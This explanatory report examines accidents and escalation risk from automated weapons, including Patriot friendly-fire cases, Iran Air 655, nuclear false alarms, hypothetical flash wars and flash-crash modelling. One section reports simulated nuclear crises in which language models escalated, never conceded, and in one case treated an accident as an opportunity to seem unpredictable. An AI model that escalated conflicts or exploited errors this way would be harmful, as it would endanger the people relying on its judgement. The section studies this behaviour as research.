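Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors.

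One was the computer's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles. It covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

Another factor was a missing identification signal. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which automatically answers coded radio queries. The battery sent an encrypted query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning its crew. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of an enemy missile, so a fault on a friendly aircraft made it more likely to be classified as one.

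The crew could not easily check the computer's answer. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters, but a human crew still launched the missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had really been a missile.

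The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The accident fits Perrow's theory better than the Knight accident does, because several failures in different organisations had to coincide. The fit is imperfect, since the British inquiry also blamed poor planning of the aircraft's route.

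### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

On 2 April, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to radar interference. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare the launchers. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared its supposed target, it switched to its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

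The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on two points. It says two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that the command post ordered the launch. Hawley, who had studied the Army's investigation, gives a fuller explanation, but he was writing 14 years later, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine which account is right.

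If Hawley is right, the standby rule is an example of Perrow's point that safety devices can add dangerous interactions, because the precaution meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

The summary also says the matching reports made all the operators more confident. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, as with the trading models Ross and colleagues tested.

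### How operators lose control of the decision

Hawley's 2007 report attributes the accidents partly to automation bias, the tendency of people monitoring a machine to rely too much on its output.

Automation bias helps explain how a machine can in effect make a decision that is formally a person's. To overrule a computer, an operator needs time, other information and a reason to doubt it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, little information from outside the battery, and training that discouraged doubt, so their approval added little protection. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, nobody decided to shoot at it.

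The operators' job was also badly designed. They had to handle whatever the computer couldn't, but designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The inquiries can't show how much automation bias mattered. A crew might also have fired if a human lookout had told them a missile was a minute away. The crews' trust in the system was also justified in nine of the 11 American engagements.

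People had foreseen this kind of accident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and one of the investigators later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley has an interest in repeating this remark, but the Defense Science Board also noted that training exercises had already shown that the identification equipment performed poorly. Hawley says specialists can predict very well what kinds of error automation will cause, but not how many or when. The shootings were therefore unpredictable in much the same limited sense as Knight's loss.

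The Defense Science Board recommended more human control, and an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised crews to run Patriot manually. But a battery facing many ballistic missiles at once can't wait for a person to approve every shot, and Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He also reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

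### Iran Air 655

When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 on 3 July 1988, its Aegis radar and weapons system had correct information that the crew lacked. Aegis recorded its data, so Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
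|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only the type that airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator briefly picked up a military signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airfield and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner.

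Navy medical experts suggested that some of the crew then unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack they expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". One sailor kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, though his screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who passed this on to the captain did not check his own screen. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

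Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is therefore a poor explanation for the crew's mistake.

However, the way Aegis presented information may have contributed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Cox (2018) adds in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he was given accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

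More automation might not have saved the airliner either. Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so a fully automatic version would have needed a rule for classifying aircraft, and Patriot's classification rules failed in 2003.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, relied too much on Aegis even though he wasn't using it. He correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but according to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had.

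### The false nuclear alarms

In three famous false alarms, people did not believe computer warnings of a nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a mass Soviet missile launch. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, test data had entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. Radar sites detected no missiles. Some staff had been sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

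At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, and a few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 missiles launched from land. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traces these numbers to a faulty circuit. NORAD, the warning headquarters, continuously sent messages to other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit was randomly replacing zeros with twos.

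Staff concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real. They said that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers. The direct readings from the sensors didn't pass through the faulty circuit, so they were a much better check than a second Patriot battery.

The staff also had a lot of practice at doubting the system. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980 the staff held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. The Patriot crews' training, by contrast, had not focused on recognising false alarms.

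The alarm still triggered orders for bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes, because the rules required this even when the data was doubtful, according to the defence secretary's memo to the president (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). A flying command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

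Hart and Goldwater said that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The defence secretary agreed that the safeguards had worked but called the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real alarm. This would be the opposite of automation bias and could be just as dangerous.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the report was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. He doubted the warning even though tension was high and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, so people can doubt such warnings even when relations aren't calm.

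The officers who handled these alarms generally had more time than the Patriot crew. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, though one from a submarine could have arrived sooner. The alarms suggest that human judgement works best as a safeguard when people have some time to decide, can check a separate source of evidence and have seen the machine be wrong before.

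### Weapons and rules in 2026

For decades, militaries have fielded weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person approving each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles, and munitions like the Harpy, which circles an area and then dives onto enemy radars.

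American specialists disagree about how much further to automate weapons. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, challenges the Pentagon to rethink the debate about human involvement and examines how autonomous weapons could attack important targets, protect forces and deny ground to an enemy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should keep meaningful human control.

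The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that people supervise from this review, such as those that defend a ship or base against a sudden missile attack, much as Patriot's automatic mode does.

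The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hawley says that air-defence crews had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he says, the Army could meet it by having little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

International rules specific to these weapons are even weaker. In 2019, governments negotiating under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 nonbinding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Under a later mandate, the negotiators are to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

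The best-known recent case, from Libya in 2020, is also the least certain, so it is poor evidence of what autonomous weapons do. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters there. Some news reports called this the first time a machine had killed people without a human deciding to. But the panel did not make clear whether the Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets at the time or whether it killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that a person has to approve each attack.

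### Lethal errors and large effects

The Patriot shootings show that a narrow system with no goal in the strong sense can contribute to lethal mistakes while a trained crew supervises it. The shootings killed three people but did not change the course of the war.

The response to the shootings could have done more damage than they did. After the second, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Iraq fired no more of them, but an enemy with more missiles could have killed many people while crews waited for permission.

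The downing of Iran Air 655, which killed 290 people, is a much better example of a large effect, and Cox writes that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. But it is weak evidence that narrow systems cause such effects through their own errors, because Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The nuclear alarms could have led to far greater harm than any of the accidents, but people kept them from escalating.

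None of these cases shows an automated weapon causing a large effect mainly through its own error. The record may be too reassuring, because if officers had believed a false nuclear alarm, there might have been no inquiry afterward. Also, the other side's weapons did not respond automatically in any of these cases. After the Vincennes fired, Iranian commanders ordered their speedboats to stop fighting and search for survivors, which an automated force might not have done.

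## Whether automated forces could escalate a war by accident

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated forces on both sides respond to each other and start or widen the fighting faster than people can intervene. Nobody has observed one, so the evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with markets, and games.

### The argument from speed

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) starts with a system's damage potential, which is how much harm it could do before someone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes.

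A launcher that holds 16 missiles and fires one every five seconds at the wrong aircraft will be empty in less than 80 seconds. If a person has to approve each shot, they can stop after the first mistake. A supervisor who only monitors the launcher and needs two minutes to understand the problem will be too late to stop any of the shots. Other launchers of the same type probably have the same fault, so many could fail at once.

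The second part of the argument is about how the two sides' weapons interact, since each side's weapons follow rules that the other side doesn't know and has never tested its own weapons against. Scharre compares this with the flash crash of 2010, in which rival firms' programs reacted to one another. CNAS (2021), the American think tank where Scharre works, adds that if combat became too fast for people, they might lose control of how a war ends as well as how it escalates.

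Machines are also harder to instruct than soldiers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre points out that a government can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war. The instruction is ambiguous, but soldiers will roughly understand it. For a narrow weapon, someone has to turn the instruction into a list of conditions, and "don't start a war" is hard to write that way.

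### A border incident, step by step

The incident below is invented. East and West are neighbouring countries, and all their automated systems are narrow.

| Minutes | What happens | Who could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A navigation fault takes an Eastern patrol drone 300 metres into Western territory | The drone's operator, if the fault shows on the screen |
| 0:20 | A Western gun that fires automatically at intruding drones shoots it down | The gun's supervisor, who has had 20 seconds |
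| 1:30 | An armed Eastern drone with a rule to return fire attacks the gun and kills two soldiers | An Eastern supervisor, who knows only that the gun fired first |
| 3:00 | Western radar traces the armed drone to its launch site, and a rocket launcher fires at the site | A Western supervisor, who knows only that two soldiers are dead |
| 5:00 | Eastern radar tracks the rockets back to the launcher, and Eastern artillery fires at it | An Eastern supervisor, whose own troops are now under fire |
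| 10:00 | The launchers nearby have used the ammunition they had ready | Commanders on both sides, who can refuse to reload |
| 30:00 | Political leaders receive the first reports, each saying that the other side attacked | The leaders |

After the navigation fault, every system works as its designers intended. A careful government might well adopt any of these rules, and testing one country's weapons alone would not reveal the danger. People could step in at every stage, but the early supervisors have too little time to do so and the later ones have a reason not to.

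As with feedback loops in markets, the exchange dies out if each attack triggers fewer than one further attack on average. If each triggers more than one on average, the exchange tends to grow until the weapons run out or somebody stops it.

Suppose each side's systems answer an attack with 1.2 attacks on average. A reply and a counter-reply together then multiply the number of attacks by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the exchange grows. If one side requires a person to approve each reply, and its officers refuse half of them, its average drops to 0.6. The product drops to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the exchange dies out. In principle, then, caution on one side is enough to stop the escalation, but that side has to leave some attacks unanswered.

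Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes the same problem in a cyber conflict. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information. B's defensive software traces the intrusion and attacks A's network, and A's software responds. Once the number of attacks passes a preset limit, the programs also attack new networks. Even if people notice early, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off if both stopped, but a country that stops alone leaves itself exposed.

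Political pressure could make the rules automated forces follow more dangerous. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine millions of drones guarding borders, with "red lines" written into their software. In this scenario, leaders tighten the rules during negotiations to look tough, and can't loosen them without looking weak. One violation then triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line, and the fighting spreads until almost everybody is dead.

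Critch and Tsimerman class this story as intentional killing by states, because the states meant to kill some people. People who deploy weapons, unlike those who deploy pricing software, intend harm, so only its scale or target can be accidental.

### How war differs from a market

Scharre uses the flash crash to explain how programs that each follow sensible rules can cause a disaster together, but war and markets differ in several ways.

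| | Share markets | War |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | Everyone who trades on an exchange has to follow its rules | The laws of war apply to both sides, but nobody can reliably enforce them during a battle |
| A referee | An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once | None |
| Losses | Mostly money, and exchanges can cancel some trades | Deaths, which nobody can reverse |
| Secrecy | Firms hide their strategies, but regulators can get their records later | Each side hides its weapons and rules, and may never share its records |
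| Deception | Often illegal, as Sarao's fake orders were | Expected, and often lawful |

Most of these differences make war more dangerous. Scharre writes that war has no arbiter to call "time out", and Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) likewise points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from accidents. After the flash crash, regulators could reconstruct the trading and write new rules, but two armies that had just fought each other would be unlikely to share their data.

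An enemy can deliberately cause an accident by deceiving an automated system. Scharre distinguishes sending a system false data from "behavioral hacking", which means learning how it behaves and exploiting that. In the border incident, a third country that knew the Western gun's rule could start the exchange by flying a drone with Eastern markings across the border.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, co-written by a serving US Army officer, proposes a treaty to create a missing safeguard against escalation. An "escalation metric" would combine signs such as the numbers of fighters, fronts and weapon types. If it rose too fast, every AI weapon on both sides would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued. The paper acknowledges that an aggressor could try to gain ground without triggering the pause.

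China's stock market circuit breaker may have encouraged investors to sell before it closed the market, and an army close to the threshold for a pause would have a similar reason to seize what it could first. An enemy that learned to fake the signal could also switch off its opponent's weapons just before an attack. The proposal seems most useful for incidents that neither side wanted, because both sides would then gain from a pause.

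### Perimeter and the launch pledges

Automating nuclear launch would give a simple system more destructive power than any other use of automation. The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s when it built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and it would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the high command was still in contact. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, a few officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

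In these accounts, Perimeter passed authority to surviving officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the system only as fast and automated. Without those officers, Perimeter would have been a narrow system able to start the largest possible nuclear attack.

A system like this can make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that their country will retaliate even if they are dead have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But CSIS warns that attacks meant to blind a nuclear rival could set off a "dead hand" response. Requiring both explosions and a loss of contact protects well against a single faulty sensor, but less well against an event that could produce both signs, such as an accidental nuclear explosion near a command post.

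Several governments have said they will keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre mentions an American policy in the Nuclear Posture Review, similar public statements by Britain and France, and an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. He would like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which also include Russia, to make a joint statement.

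Nobody can easily check such promises. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether software or a person makes a decision, and no country will let a rival inspect its nuclear operations. Scharre thinks the promises are useful anyway, because a government that considers automatic launch unwise has no reason to adopt it even if a rival does.

But the promises cover decisions about using nuclear weapons, not the conventional fighting that could lead to their use. The crew that shot down the Tornado was formally in control, and keeping a person in control of nuclear weapons may also provide little protection if that person has only a few minutes and a computer's warning to go on.

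### Brakes that markets lack

War also has limits on its speed that a stock market doesn't. The first is distance. A trading program can respond to news from another city within thousandths of a second, but Scharre notes that missiles may take 20 minutes to arrive and that an exchange of them could last several hours. He expects even a fast ground invasion to take at least days. So leaders would usually have some time to act, though the soldiers under attack might not.

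Ammunition is the second limit on accidental escalation. An army can fire each missile only once, whereas high-frequency traders in the flash crash passed the same contracts back and forth thousands of times. The launcher in the earlier example is dangerous for 80 seconds, then harmless until somebody reloads it. This limit would be weaker if both sides had many thousands of drones ready.

Governments also choose where to use automatic modes and what the weapons may do in them. In the border incident, the systems could fire only at intruding drones and at the places attacks had come from. The clash could become a war only if leaders ordered further attacks or had given the systems much wider permission in advance. Scharre expects only isolated use of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and thinks fighting too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away.

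Scharre makes an exception for cyberspace, where a conflict could unfold in minutes. Copying an attack program costs almost nothing, so distance and limited ammunition would do little to slow the exchange. The loop described in Defense One is therefore the most plausible kind of flash war in the near future, although much of the damage would be to computers rather than people.

The brakes are good reasons to doubt that machines would fight a whole war before anyone could stop them. They protect less well against a slower escalation, in which machines kill some soldiers within minutes and leaders decide over the following days to retaliate. The leaders would have plenty of time, but they might wrongly believe that the other side had meant to attack.

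### Wargames with human players

RAND published the results of a wargame in 2020, long before today's AI agents existed. It imagined a conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had many autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, recounts the moves:

1. China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
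2. China then tried to stop civilian ships from leaving Japan and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
3. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft.
4. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
5. China launched a large missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew.

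RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame had led to inadvertent escalation. But the players' decisions could explain the escalation at least as well. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed machines carried little risk, and its opponents decided to respond with an attack that killed people. Earlier in the game, China had only watched when Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic during an exercise.

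RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack than when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, but this left China with the initiative. A cautious country may therefore feel pressure to automate more. The game is evidence that such a conflict is conceivable, but its likelihood can't be estimated from a single game.

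CSIS designed its two games, held in early 2023, as an experiment. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would get worse. They randomly assigned players to two groups, only one of which knew how much Purple relied on AI.

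The groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, partly because better information can reduce uncertainty.

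This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because an experiment with 29 players can miss fairly large effects. The one significant difference came after Purple's large conventional attack, when players who did not know about its AI chose a harsher conventional response. People made every decision for Green, so the games tested how people react to a rival's AI, not how automated weapons react to each other.

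CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would be unlikely to predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a forecasting program, but the Western gun in the border incident doesn't estimate the probability of war before it fires. CSIS is probably right that no senior leader would hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm, but a flash war could start after leaders had handed over only the small decisions.

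Autonomous weapons could also make leaders more willing to start a war deliberately. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation submitted in 2023 and published in July 2026, uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that these weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of winning, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and the dissertation describes each as marginal.

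The dissertation also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a proposed military intervention, which counts against the idea that voters will accept any war in which robots do the fighting. A war that leaders choose because they expect few casualties is not an accident, even if nobody intended robots to make war more likely.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

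Games between language models can show how some automated decision-makers respond to accidents, deadlines and objectives in a simulated crisis. But language models are not narrow systems. They can reason about bluffs, reputations and history, which a missile battery can't, so the games cannot show how automated weapons would behave or how likely a flash war is.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Newer models have since overtaken all three. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

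Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, featured in 95 per cent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne included a rule to imitate accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only that player learned that the change was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, which is about what one would expect. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, 20 such actions give a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, chance of at least one.

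Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen a wider campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The software raised both choices to all-out war.

The accident rule is the part of the study most relevant to narrow systems, because it is a few lines of code with no understanding or goal. It shows how an error can turn a limited attack into a catastrophe when a crisis is already severe. The same error near the bottom of the escalation ladder would have done far less harm. But Payne chose the probabilities and the size of the jumps, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real weapons would fail in this way.

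The models sometimes took advantage of accidents. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now see it as unpredictable and that this was an opportunity. An accident may therefore lead to deliberate escalation as well as misunderstanding.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

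Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human wars. They argue that the games provide data about language models, whereas wargames exist to study how people make decisions. They also suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but include little about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

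League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran games between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The AI players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

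League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes from the game's objective rather than the models' character. Payne's rules fit this explanation, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to pick from a list, so either the objective or the choice of moves could explain the results.

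Repeating the same runs would not be enough, because a model's bias appears in every run. In another set of League and Dawson's games, about the Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model in one scenario, changing the objective and the choice of moves separately. If the objective causes the escalation, air-defence batteries that follow fixed rules would not escalate for that reason, but they could still return fire at each other.

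## Whether models can foresee such events

Regulators could halt trading before a flash crash if they could forecast it. If they knew only that a market had become fragile, they could still tighten trading limits in advance. Analysts can study these risks with four kinds of model, each suited to a different part of the problem.

| Method | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
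| Agent-based model | The rules and numbers of each kind of trader | Combinations of rules that tend to cause a crash | Whatever the modeller leaves out, such as traders who adapt |
| Self-exciting model | A precise record of when events happened | How much activity comes from earlier activity | Who is trading, why, and how far prices will fall |
| Hazard analysis | A map of the parts, or of who controls what | Dangerous failures and instructions | Rival systems that nobody has put on the map |
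| Probability model of conflict | The chance of escalation at each step | The overall chance of a war | Links between one incident and the next |

### A flash crash in a simulation

An agent-based model simulates many actors, each following its own programmed rules, so that researchers can observe the overall result. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) adapted one that other researchers had fitted to the trading records of 6 May 2010. At full size it has 6,500 small traders, 2,500 longer-term buyers and sellers, 1,600 opportunistic traders, 320 market makers and 16 high-frequency traders. None of these traders can forecast or learn. The high-frequency traders act about three times a second, and the small traders about once every two hours.

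The researchers then add a seller that follows the same 9 per cent rule as Waddell & Reed's program. The high-frequency traders may hold only 120 shares each, so the 16 of them can absorb only 1,920. In the run that Paulin and colleagues describe, offers to buy fall almost to zero and the price plunges, even though no actor has a rule about crashes. The price recovers once the selling ends.

The simulation is most useful for trying out different rules. Paulin and colleagues tested 77 combinations of order size and frequency, running each 100 times. Crashes became more likely as the seller's orders got larger or more frequent, but at each frequency they almost never happened below a certain order size. Two sellers who each place an order every 20 seconds have the same effect as one who does so every 10 seconds. A rule that is safe for one firm can therefore become dangerous when several firms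 adopt it, as happened with portfolio insurance.

Reproducing a past crash is much easier than predicting a new one. The researchers knew the 9 per cent figure only because investigators had published it. They didn't know how often the real program placed orders, so they chose an average of once every 10 seconds after seeing how often each setting produced a crash. Even then, the simulated crash came about 33 minutes after the selling started, compared with about 13 minutes in 2010. The earlier model had allowed orders only within ten price steps of the best price, so it could not produce trades at placeholder prices. Paulin and colleagues relaxed that limit for the small traders, and the simulated falls became steeper and more realistic. Their simulated traders still don't react to turbulence, so the simulated market calms down sooner than the real one did.

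Their model also includes the lenders and funds that could turn a crash into lasting damage. Suppose a fund buys $50 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of borrowed money, so it owes four times its own money. If prices fall 5 per cent, the shares are worth $47.5 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $7.5 million, so it now owes more than five times its own money. To get back to four times, it has to sell $10 million of shares, which lowers prices for every other fund that holds them. In some settings the system was more stable when funds' holdings were more alike, which surprised the researchers. This result may hold in real markets, or it may come from the model's simplifications.

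In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2014) used another agent-based model and found that when high-frequency traders cancelled more of their orders, flash crashes became more frequent but shorter. A regulator who discouraged cancellations might therefore make crashes rarer but longer.

### Events that trigger other events

A self-exciting model needs no information about traders or their rules. It uses only the times of past events, such as changes in a price, and treats each event as a possible trigger of others. Seismologists use the same method for aftershocks. The standard version, the Hawkes process, gives the rate of events at time *t* as

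rate(*t*) = *μ* + *n* × Σ *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here *μ* is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum covers all earlier events, which occurred at times *t*ᵢ, and *h* describes how quickly an event's influence fades. The branching ratio *n* is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly.

If *n* is below 1, one outside shock triggers *n* events on average, those trigger *n*² more, and so on. Counting the shock itself, the average total is 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *n*). That is 2 events when *n* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.98. If *n* is above 1, the chain may never die out.

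Markets clearly generate some of their own volatility. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) cites research showing that most large price jumps within a day happen independently of news. Estimating *n* has been much harder.

*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimates *n* from price changes in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash. The estimate rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, a rise the paper links to automated trading. By the formula, a shock that led to about 1.4 price changes in total in the late 1990s led to between 3 and 5 after 2007.

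Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found *n* close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They argued that one price change can trigger another hours or days later, and that the earlier study missed this because it used windows of at most 30 minutes. When they applied the earlier method to artificial data generated with *n* set to exactly 1, it gave values below 1 that rose over the years, much like the original result. If they are right, automation made the market react faster to its own price changes without making it react more strongly.

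Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* by simulating events that never triggered each other but had a changing background rate. The fitted value of *n* was close to 1, though the true value was 0. Fitting the model to customer arrivals at a café could produce the same error, because customers arrive together at lunchtime when they are hungry, even if none of them attracts another.

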